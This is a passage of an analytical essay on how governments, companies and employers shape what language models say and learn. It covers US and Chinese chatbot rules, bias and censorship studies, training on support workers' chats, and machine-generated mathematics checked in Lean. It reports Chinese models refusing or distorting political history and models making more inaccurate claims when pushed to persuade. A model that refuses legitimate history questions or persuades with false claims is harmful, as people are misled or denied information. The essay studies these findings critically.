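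On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be neutral and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

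One of the order's complaints is about a plain error by an image generator, which changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. But the order's definition of DEI also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Large experiments with fictitious job applications have found that American employers, on average, favour applicants with white-sounding names. If an official asks a model whether employers do this, a truthful model has to report the finding, and it could hardly discuss the possible explanations without mentioning a concept that the order treats as dogma.

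In practice the neutrality principle is less strict than it sounds. It permits a political judgement if users can easily find out about it, so a vendor can comply by disclosing the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations.

In December 2025, the White House budget office, under Russell Vought, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every vendor must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency may also ask what the filters block, whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy another government, and how the model performed in the vendor's own bias tests. It may request features that make a model cite its sources, which would bring back something like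 the author in Foucault's sense. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Vought's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage, then for the best case against it, and compare the two answers for length, warmth and willingness to help. This tests whether the answers are symmetrical, not whether they are true. A model that invented statistics for both sides would pass, and one that used only sound evidence might fail on a topic where most of the evidence favoured one side.

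The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, proposed its own tests. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let officials assess a model at any time against benchmarks they didn't have to disclose. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a June draft no longer mentioned DEI but kept the unannounced tests. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft.

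The companies won many concessions in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the clause dropped most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke it, the vendor pays no more than 25% of the order's value towards removing the model.

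The government kept its right to test for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. A vendor that has to guess which answers will count as ideological may have its model avoid whole subjects.

The rules are still changing. The GSA will follow its clause with formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On 20 October the Pentagon gave its buyers template contract language and told them that they must comply with the White House directives, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it. The rules apply only to what the government buys, but a company might find it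 cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two.

### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require chatbots that companies offer to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. An early draft required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final text asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy.

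In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, set numerical criteria for the assessment. A national standard based on the same scheme, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five categories. Eight risks concern core socialist values and include inciting subversion of state power and damaging the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical advice.

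Companies write the questions themselves, to cover the listed risks, and have to keep them up to date.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

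A chatbot that refused every question would pass the second test and fail the third. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so the standard requires it to discuss these subjects as well as to refuse some questions. This fits Foucault's argument about sex, that bans were a small part of a larger effort to make people talk about it. The company must also sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. A model may therefore never learn some of what it would otherwise have to refuse to discuss.

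A company may mark its own test or hire someone to do it, but the regulator also asks its own questions. In 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company that had failed its first attempt and received no clear explanation. The staff asked other companies for advice, guessed what was wrong and passed months later. Failure keeps a product off the market, which is a much heavier penalty than losing an American government contract. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

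The critique of capital explains why vendors in both countries comply, because they want access to a market, and why American vendors lobbied for a clause that would be cheaper to comply with. It explains less about the list of 31 risks, since the Chinese state isn't selling anything when it decides which questions about its history a chatbot should refuse.

### A company's own rule

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI instructed models not to lie or pursue an agenda of their own, and to present the main positions on contested questions fairly without giving equal weight to claims that the evidence contradicts. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. Honesty and transparency is one of them, and faithfulness to what people intend is the foundation. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance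 on style and left more to the model's judgement, which makes it harder for outsiders to identify a specific rule that an answer has broken.

OpenAI also wrote its own test for political bias, which it described in October 2025. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. Another model graded the answers for faults such as expressing a personal opinion, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Failing the test carries no outside penalty, but an American agency may ask for this sort of evaluation and would then judge neutrality by a measure the vendor designed.

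### Do models from different countries answer differently?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, prompted a range of models to describe about 4,000 political figures and then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. This method avoids the refusals and stock replies that direct questions about a model's politics often produce. Models from different regions rated different people favourably, and the same model's ratings changed between English and Chinese.

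Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused under 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

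Pan and Xu found that answers differed more between Chinese and American models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English. This suggests that Chinese models differ partly because developers intervened, and not only because the models learned from a censored internet. The comparison can't separate the effect of the official tests from that of companies' own caution, though a company that expects a test has good reason to be cautious.

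Censorship can affect American models too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found text from China's state-coordinated media in widely used training data, and found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. A government that controls what people publish in a language influences any model trained on text in that language, without having to approve the model. This may be the most effective form of control discussed here.

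Some evidence also supports the complaint behind the American order. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw most of the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced this impression. But the study measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who is mistaken about the facts.

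### Persuasion and accuracy

These tests mainly grade answers to set questions, but people may change their minds over a longer conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The models were most persuasive, but also less accurate, when the researchers told them to pack their arguments with facts and evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across the experiments, methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

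This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. Telling a model to use made-up information made it no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only about 2.5 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce many factual claims runs out of true ones, and that the number of claims impresses listeners.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Few voters would have such a conversation without being paid, so the effect on a real campaign is probably smaller. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

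That last result is a problem for the American rules, which call for both truthfulness and neutrality. If an official deducts points for every false claim, the model's arguments for one side will score lower, and the vendor may look biased. If the official wants equal scores, the vendor could get them by letting the other side's arguments become less accurate. Both research teams also used language models to check most of the claims, after comparing the models' judgments with people's, so the evidence on whether chatbots tell the truth depends partly on which claims a language model rates as true.

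### Are language models an apparatus of power-knowledge?

Some recent papers apply Foucault's vocabulary directly to language models. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, call the models a new "apparatus of power-knowledge" whose answers reflect how authority is distributed in their training data. They report no measurements of their own to support this. They suggest, for instance, that scientific consensus enters a model through the "statistical dominance of peer-reviewed text", but web pages far outnumber journal articles in most large training sets. Developers' later training also changes which sources a model's answers follow.

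Their own evidence is a reading of four official frameworks for teaching people about AI. They find that all four teach people to use AI carefully but contain little about who controls the models, though they grant that one explicitly addresses equity, labour and democracy. This is a reasonable finding about these four documents, but they also claim that the omission "is not accidental" because the bodies that write such courses are typically those that build AI systems. The frameworks come from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, none of which makes a leading chatbot.

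Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, compare Big Tech's content moderation with the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo. They find centralised gatekeepers, excluded voices and appeals to high principle in both. They concede that a platform can't excommunicate anyone. It also can't put anyone under house arrest, as the Inquisition did with Galileo. They chose the two cases and the five points of comparison themselves, and checked their reading by exchanging notes with each other, so they show that one can draw the parallel but not that the two systems work in the same way. Some of their supporting figures are also doubtful. They write that language models summarise 62% of English-language newsfeed impressions, but the 2024 report they cite is based on surveys of news audiences, which are a poor way to count impressions.

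Lund and Teel also argue that all knowledge systems select and that "selectivity is always a form of power". If so, even a dictionary is an apparatus of power-knowledge, and the term doesn't distinguish ChatGPT from other knowledge systems. The narrower claim that governments affect what models present as true has much better support from researchers who counted refusals and traced training data, mostly without drawing on Foucault.

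### A true statement is true whoever certifies it

An obvious objection is that if a model's answer is true, it shouldn't matter who approved it. Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist, whatever any regulator or company decides. Mathematics is the clearest case, since a program can check a proof without any information about who wrote it.

In the inaugural lecture, Foucault granted that no institution decides whether a particular statement is true. In the interview, he explained that by "truth" he meant the rules for separating true from false and for giving power to what counts as true, rather than the true statements themselves. His use of the word has led readers to suspect him of relativism ever since, and "accepted as true" would have been better.

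His example of the difference was Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of heredity in 1866. On Foucault's account, Mendel was right but not yet "within the true", because he treated a hereditary trait as an object separate from the species and counted it over generations, which biologists of his time didn't do. By contrast, the botanist Matthias Schleiden, who denied that plants reproduce sexually, was wrong in a way that his colleagues could recognise and correct. Mendel's results were true from the start, but no one could use them until biologists accepted them around 1900, sixteen years after his death.

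The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that an official test can make an answer true, and critics of such tests need it to explain what was wrong with the answer about Liu. But it applies only where a model has made a statement. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 has made no false statement, and the refusal would count as a success under the Chinese standard. Someone who already knows about the killings can look elsewhere, but a student who has never heard of them has no error to notice in the refusal.

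## Training an assistant on the work of skilled employees

The knowledge in a chatbot's answers comes from people, not from a government that tests those answers. Many of these people produced it while being paid to do something else. In 2020 a large American software company began giving its customer-support staff an assistant that had learned from earlier chats, especially those of the most successful employees. Newer staff improved a great deal, while the best staff hardly improved. The company had been paying for its employees' time, and now it also had a rough working copy of their skill. Marx and Foucault both wrote about employers who acquire knowledge in this way, though Foucault thought that Marxists began their account too late.

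### Turning time into labour

In his 1973 lectures in Rio, published as *Truth and Juridical Forms*, Foucault described the rules of a factory for about four hundred women. They could leave the building only on Sundays, under escort. They heard mass in a chapel inside, because they might have met outsiders in the parish church. They earned no wages, only a lump sum of 40 to 80 francs a year, which they received when they left for good. Foucault let his audience wonder whether the rules came from a prison, a convent or a reformatory before he told them it was a factory. He said that 40,000 women in the textile mills of south-eastern France lived under rules like these in the early nineteenth century.

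Most of these factories soon failed, partly because an owner who housed a fixed workforce could not shrink it in a slump. Employers turned to looser arrangements, such as workers' housing and savings banks. Savings kept a dismissed worker alive until employers needed him again. But in his lecture of 28 March 1973, Foucault pointed out that savings could also pay for a strike. Employers responded by putting their own representatives into the banks.

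Foucault told these stories to correct an assumption he found in Hegel's followers and the young Marx, that labour is what human beings essentially do. In the text of the March lecture that Harcourt circulated, Foucault answered that people's time is by nature also "pleasure, discontinuity, festivity, rest". Turning that time into labour power, the capacity to work that a worker can sell, takes timetables, foremen, schools and savings banks. In Rio he called these small everyday powers "infrapower" and argued that there could be no surplus value without them. On this view, power produces the workforce that an economic system needs, as well as protecting the system once it exists.

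Elden (2015), in *A More Marxist Foucault?*, notes another remark from the same course, that prison and wage labour are "historical twins". Both treat time as a quantity, which an employer pays for and a judge takes away. Foucault didn't claim that either had caused the other. In *Discipline and Punish*, he wrote more generally that the accumulation of men and the accumulation of capital cannot be separated. By the former he meant gathering large numbers of people and making them useful together. An owner could not profit from four hundred workers without some way of organising them, and a country could not support a growing population without increasing production.

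Marx would probably have accepted most of this. *Capital* has long chapters on factory discipline and on the violence that drove English peasants off the land, so he did not think that people became workers naturally. Elden notes that Foucault said he felt closer to those historical chapters than to the opening on commodities. Foucault's real opponents were French Marxists of his own day, who treated schools and prisons as supports for an economy that came first.

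### Workers' small inventions

Foucault also argued in Rio that these institutions extracted knowledge in two ways. A factory built up knowledge about its workers by watching and comparing them, as an asylum did with its patients. It also took knowledge from its workers, who were always finding better ways to do things. Supervisors wrote down these "little inventions and discoveries", as Foucault called them. This added to the factory's technical knowledge, which management could use to tighten its control.

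Suppose a spinner finds a way to rejoin a broken thread in ten seconds instead of twenty. She gains a little rest, but loses it once the foreman notices and makes ten seconds the standard for everyone. Foucault thought schools had worked in a similar way, since teachers built their methods from children's own ways of coping with school tasks.

He gave no factory records to support this. The American engineer Frederick Taylor provides better evidence, because he openly recommended the practice. In 1911 he gave managers the job of "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" that workmen possessed and reducing it to rules. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) takes the passage from the American Marxist Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that Taylor's managers separated planning from doing and then used their monopoly of knowledge to control each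 step. Pasquinelli also revives the work of Romano Alquati, who studied the Olivetti computer factory in Italy in the early 1960s. Alquati noticed that even workers on routine jobs constantly measure, judge and adjust, and that the product would be worth less if they stopped.

### Marx and Macherey

In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858, Marx argued that capital absorbs "the accumulation of knowledge and of skill", so that it seems to belong to the machine and no longer to the workers. He called the shared knowledge of a society its "general intellect". He expected production to come to depend more on this knowledge than on hours worked, at which point labour time would no longer make sense as a measure of wealth. In *Capital*, ten years later, he was less hopeful, and called machinery the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes.

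The French philosopher Pierre Macherey brought Foucault and Marx together in an essay that Viewpoint Magazine published in English. He began by setting out exactly what a wage buys. The worker does something closer to renting out his labour power, for certain hours and in a certain place, while the capacity itself stays in his body. If he sold it outright, he would be a slave. The employer pays roughly what it costs to keep the worker and his family going, and gets the use of a capacity that can produce more than that. The difference is the employer's profit, even though both sides have received what the contract promised.

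Macherey argued that this bargain depends on separating a person's capacity from its use, which is not natural. Foucault's small powers bring about this separation by turning someone with a particular body and habits into a "productive subject", whose performance an employer can measure by a common standard. Macherey added that he wasn't trying to make Foucault a Marxist.

Macherey's comparison with renting also helps show what is new in the customer-support case. A weaver who left the mill took her skill with her, and the owner kept only what the foreman had managed to write down. A support agent also keeps her skill when she leaves, but if software has stored ten thousand of her chats and a model has learned from them, the company keeps a usable imitation of that skill after the rental ends. The wage contract, as he describes it, does not cover the company's continued use of this imitation.

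### Pasquinelli's labour theory of automation

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argued that inventors design machines largely by copying the way people already divide up their work. He calls this a labour theory of automation and takes it from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of people with little training did the additions and subtractions. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the work of the people who added and subtracted.

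Babbage saw another advantage in dividing work. An employer who gives a whole job to one person must pay for the hardest skill it requires, even during the easy parts. If he splits the job up, he can pay for only the skill each step needs, so dividing labour is also a way to measure and price it.

Pasquinelli thinks machine learning takes this a step further, because the program finds the patterns in the work by itself. He calls it "the automation of automation". The support assistant fits this description well, since its training process did something equivalent to Taylor's stopwatch analysis without a person having to break a good chat into its parts. However, nobody could read the resulting rules as they could read Taylor's.

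Other parts of the theory fit less well. Pasquinelli says that employers have historically automated where labour is expensive and workers resist, though he allows for other factors. Most of the support agents worked in the Philippines, where wages are low and call-centre unions are weak. The company had a more ordinary motive. Staff turnover in the industry was high, and people who left took what they had learned with them. If quitting counts as a form of resistance, it is hard to think of a reason for buying a machine that wouldn't confirm the theory.

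### What the assistant learned

In *Generative AI at Work*, released as a working paper in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an assistant used at a company that sells software to small businesses. The company's agents answer technical questions by text chat. An outside firm built the assistant on a version of OpenAI's GPT and trained it further on past chats. Each transcript was labelled with its results, including whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and with whether the agent was a top performer. The model could therefore learn how good agents' messages differ from those of other agents.

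During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent could see these suggestions, and could edit or ignore them. On average, agents followed well under half.

After a small pilot, the company gave people access at different times, mostly over the winter of 2020–21. This allowed the economists to compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet. The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

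effect = (change among agents with the assistant) − (change among agents without it)

Suppose both groups solve 2 problems an hour in October. By January the agents with the assistant solve 2.5, and the others solve 2.2 because the product has become easier to use. The assistant's effect is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3 problems an hour, which is 15% of the starting level. A before-and-after comparison of the agents with the assistant alone would have given 25%. The method assumes that without the assistant both groups would have improved equally. Nobody can observe that directly, but the economists checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the assistant was introduced.

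The real effect, across 5,172 agents, was also about 15%. It was about 30% for the least skilled and least experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of the stronger ones, which suggests that the assistant was passing on the stronger agents' methods. The assistant helped most with fairly unusual problems. An agent may see such a problem only a few times a year, but the company's records held enough cases for the model to learn from.

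When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had learned something. Braverman would have expected them to lose skill. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often. The job was probably better for a nervous newcomer than it had been.

The economists did not set out to measure whether the assistant strengthened control, as Foucault's account of the workshop would suggest. The assistant gave no orders, and agents often disregarded it. But an experienced agent who asks for a raise is in a weaker position if a recruit can match her after two months, even if her manager watches her no more closely than before.

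### Who was paid for the knowledge?

The agents received their ordinary pay for the chats that trained the model. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could not say what happened to wages in the long run. They noted that the most skilled agents had contributed a great deal to the model and gained little from it, and asked whether companies should pay workers for such data.

Suppose a hundred agents earn $10 an hour and each solves two problems an hour. Together they solve 200 problems for $1,000, or $5 each. If they become 15% more productive, they solve 230 at about $4.35 each. Alternatively, the company can solve the same 200 with 87 agents and save $130 an hour. The firm that supplies the software will take part of the savings, and competition may lead the company to pass some on to customers. The agents whose chats trained the model get none of the savings unless their contract says so. If the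 company awards bonuses by rank, these agents may even lose money, because their colleagues have caught up.

An employer can reply that wages already cover this. Companies generally own what their employees write at work. This employer also supplied the product, the manuals and the customers, and its best agents had learned from colleagues who were never paid for teaching them. These are reasonable points, but an agent who accepted the job in 2018 could hardly have asked to be paid for a use of her chats that nobody had yet offered to pay for. Customers, who wrote half of every transcript, received only an answer to their question.

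### Screens, keystrokes and hired experts

Support work is done in writing, so records of it already existed. Most office work leaves a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, but no record of how someone made it. Developers who want a program to operate a computer by itself need examples of each step, including mistakes such as opening the wrong menu and how the person recovered from them.

In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and take occasional screenshots. The company wanted to use the records to train AI agents. It said it would not use them to assess anyone's performance.

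That promise separates the two kinds of knowledge Foucault described in Rio. Meta would take knowledge from its employees without building up knowledge about them. But the same log can serve both purposes. A record of how an engineer fixes a fault also shows how long she took and when she went to lunch. Only the company's own rule prevents it from using the log to learn about its employees, and they have no easy way to check that it follows the rule.

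Other experts have sold their knowledge deliberately. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than a hundred former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for training its systems. The support agents received no extra pay for their knowledge. The bankers' knowledge may be worth more, but OpenAI also had to pay for it because it had no bankers of its own whose daily work it could record.

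Paying someone for a piece of work doesn't settle whose knowledge went into it. In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their past or present jobs, so that it could compare its agents with human professionals. The company told them to remove confidential material first. If a consultant uploaded a market analysis from her last job, OpenAI would pay her, but not the two colleagues who wrote most of it, the client who supplied the figures or the firm that owns it.

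### Two cycles compared

Marx summed up capital in the formula M–C–M′. An owner spends money (M) on commodities (C), which include labour power, and ends with more money (M′), which he can spend in the same way. The support company's records seem to follow a similar cycle. The company trains a model on transcripts, its agents use the model, and their chats become new transcripts.

| | Money | Records |
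|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A sum of money | Transcripts and their outcomes |
| What it becomes | Labour, machines and materials | A trained model |
| Use | Making something to sell | Suggesting replies to agents |
| End point | More money | More transcripts, some containing the model's own suggestions |
| Can two firms use the same stock at once? | No | Yes |
| Is the next unit worth as much as the last? | Yes, as a means of buying | Usually less |

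The likeness begins to fail in the last two rows. A company that spends a dollar no longer has it, but it can copy a transcript or a model and keep the original. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti concluded that society gains when many firms can use the same data. They also showed why a firm might hoard its data anyway, since sharing it could help a competitor replace the firm. Such data is scarce because contracts, secrecy and law restrict access to it.

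Each additional chat record also adds less than the one before. If a fix works about half the time, the margin of error in estimating its success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of chats. It is about 10 percentage points with 100 chats, 1 point with 10,000 and a tenth of a point with a million. An agent choosing between two fixes will rarely need to know the rate to a tenth of a point. A company that wants better advice therefore needs different records, such as those of faults nobody has met before, more than it needs more of the same.

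Transcripts also lose value with age, and one about last year's software may be useless after an update. Machines also wear out and money loses value to inflation, so transcripts differ from them only in degree. But new transcripts can also contain what the old model told people to write. Pasquinelli connects this with "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on machine-made text lose variety and accuracy. He takes it as a sign that automation always depends on fresh human work, and he writes that language models are already struggling because of it. He was wrong that models were struggling. They became far more capable in the year after his lecture, and researchers had already found that mixing new synthetic text with the original human text largely prevents collapse. His claim that automation depends on human work holds in a narrower form, because if every support agent followed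 the assistant's suggestions, nobody would invent the replies that the next version ought to learn.

The cycle of records also depends on the cycle of money, because training and running a model takes chips and electricity that somebody has to buy. A co-operative of support agents could own every transcript it had written and still be unable to afford a good model.

Foucault would have objected to the comparison for another reason, which he gave in the March lecture when he warned against treating power and profit as analogous. He argued that power isn't a form of wealth that some people own, but is closer to a struggle in which the advantage changes hands, as happened with the savings banks. If this is right, a company's power over its staff doesn't grow in proportion to its stock of transcripts. Agents who discover that their best replies are being used to train their replacements can,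 for example, withhold those replies.

### Is data a form of capital?

Jathan Sadowski, a researcher on the politics of technology, argued in *When Data Is Capital* (2019) that data is a form of capital, separate from money but convertible into it under some conditions. He wanted to explain why companies collect data before they know what to do with it. Companies buy ordinary commodities to use or sell, but they accumulate capital without a fixed purpose because it can produce value in many ways. Sadowski thinks they now treat data similarly. A firm can use it to cut costs, target people, manage a system or raise its own share price.

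Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how Google first used its search records to improve searching, then found that details it didn't need for that purpose could predict which advertisements people would click. Zuboff calls these extra records "behavioural surplus" and argues that companies which sell predictions made from them have created a new kind of capitalism. The support case doesn't match this very well, because the company had hired the people it recorded and used the model to serve its customers. Her earlier book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), is closer. It describes paper mills where operators had judged the pulp by touch and smell until computers began turning the process into data that managers could read as well.

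In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a long review of Zuboff's 2019 book, Evgeny Morozov complained that she attributes to a new logic of surveillance what ordinary competition for profit would explain. In his view, companies collect data when it is profitable and stop when something else is more profitable. If so, a law against behavioural surplus would leave their power over workers, suppliers and rivals largely intact. The objection is strong in the case of the support company, which wanted quicker answers and less trouble from staff turnover, as any employer might have in 1920. It is less convincing for cases where nobody sells anything, which Morozov wasn't trying to explain.

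Such cases are the main evidence that knowledge and power have a logic of their own. Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients without selling the ranking. In April 1918, a few months after the revolution, Lenin called on Soviet Russia to study and teach Taylor's system, which he had earlier attacked as a way of enslaving people to machines. Soviet managers went on to time workers and set them targets in factories that had no private owners. A Marxist can answer that a poor country competing with capitalist ones had to squeeze its workers in the same way, and some Marxists have called the Soviet Union state capitalist for that reason. But a Marxist who gives this answer accepts that abolishing private ownership did not end the extraction of workers' knowledge.

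Foucault argued in *Discipline and Punish* that knowledge about people and capital cannot accumulate without each other. This position fits the assistant best. The company could collect transcripts because it had authority over the people who wrote them, and it turned them into a model because it expected to save money. If either the authority or the expected savings had been missing, there would probably have been no assistant. But a claim of mutual dependence is easy to satisfy, because almost everything in a modern economy depends on money and employers have to know something about their workers to employ them at all. The claim is worth testing only if it includes an estimate of how much one process would slow if someone interfered with the other.

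### What evidence would help?

One test would compare helplines that use the same software but have different owners, such as a private company, a customer-owned co-operative and a public tax office. If data is a form of capital, the private company should record the most and delete whatever costs more to keep than it returns. If all three record the same amount and apply the results to their staff in the same way, ownership matters less than Sadowski and Morozov think. A tax office also has a budget to meet, which would complicate the comparison.

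In 2023 American film actors won a contract that requires studios to get their consent, and usually to pay them, before making digital copies of them. If support agents won a royalty on every suggested reply, their reaction would show whether they had objected only to not being paid for their records, or also to working beside a model they could neither inspect nor correct. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no such arrangement to study.

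Multinationals may offer the best opportunity to test mutual dependence. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the staff's elected representatives, before it introduces technology capable of monitoring their behaviour. Most American workplaces have no such requirement. Researchers could follow one company's offices in both countries and see whether it invests less in automating the work that German staff refuse to let it record. They would have to allow for the possibility that the company trains a model on its American staff alone and then installs it in Germany, where the veto would have spared staff the recording without protecting their jobs.

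## Mathematics produced by machines

The customer-support assistant imitated people who could explain what they were doing. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, and probably nobody fully understood most of them at the time. They therefore test whether a will to knowledge can exist without a knower. They are also the hardest case for Foucault's thesis of power-knowledge, because a correct proof is valid whoever produced it and whatever they wanted.

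### The October manuscripts

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that staff gave it about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on 372. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so nobody steered the argument as it developed. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

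Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that a typical result costs between $100 and $1,000. They report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, about 234, or 6% of those it had tried. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often easy to check because a single case can refute a general claim. Most of the others were arguments meant to cover infinitely many cases. One of them, 199 pages long, proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get that result.

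The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Someone who rewrites 5 − (3 − 4) as 5 − 3 − 4 gets −2 instead of 6, and any argument that needs the result to be negative fails. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, which is not unusual for new mathematics.

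### What a proof checker guarantees

None of the three withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user writes a theorem as a formal statement, followed by its proof. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks whether the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms it uses. Lean rejects a proof if any step fails, so it would have rejected the one with the sign error.

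According to Lean's reference manual, the check means something only if the formal statement matches what people think it means and they can trust the libraries it uses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard wrote a short version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

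The kernel would reject any proof of that statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can be valid yet prove less than the paper claims.

Around 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code lacks a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but as of mid-November nobody had done them systematically.

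For some theorems, just reading the statement is hard work. In October the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly was that its code proved it.

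The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists further conditions. The whole project must compile, Lean must check the file that contains the main theorem, and the proof must use only Lean's standard axioms. Without that last condition, an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one line. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean has had one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

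A Lean check, done properly, gives very strong evidence that a formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to decide whether that statement matches the result claimed in the paper.

### How mathematicians reacted

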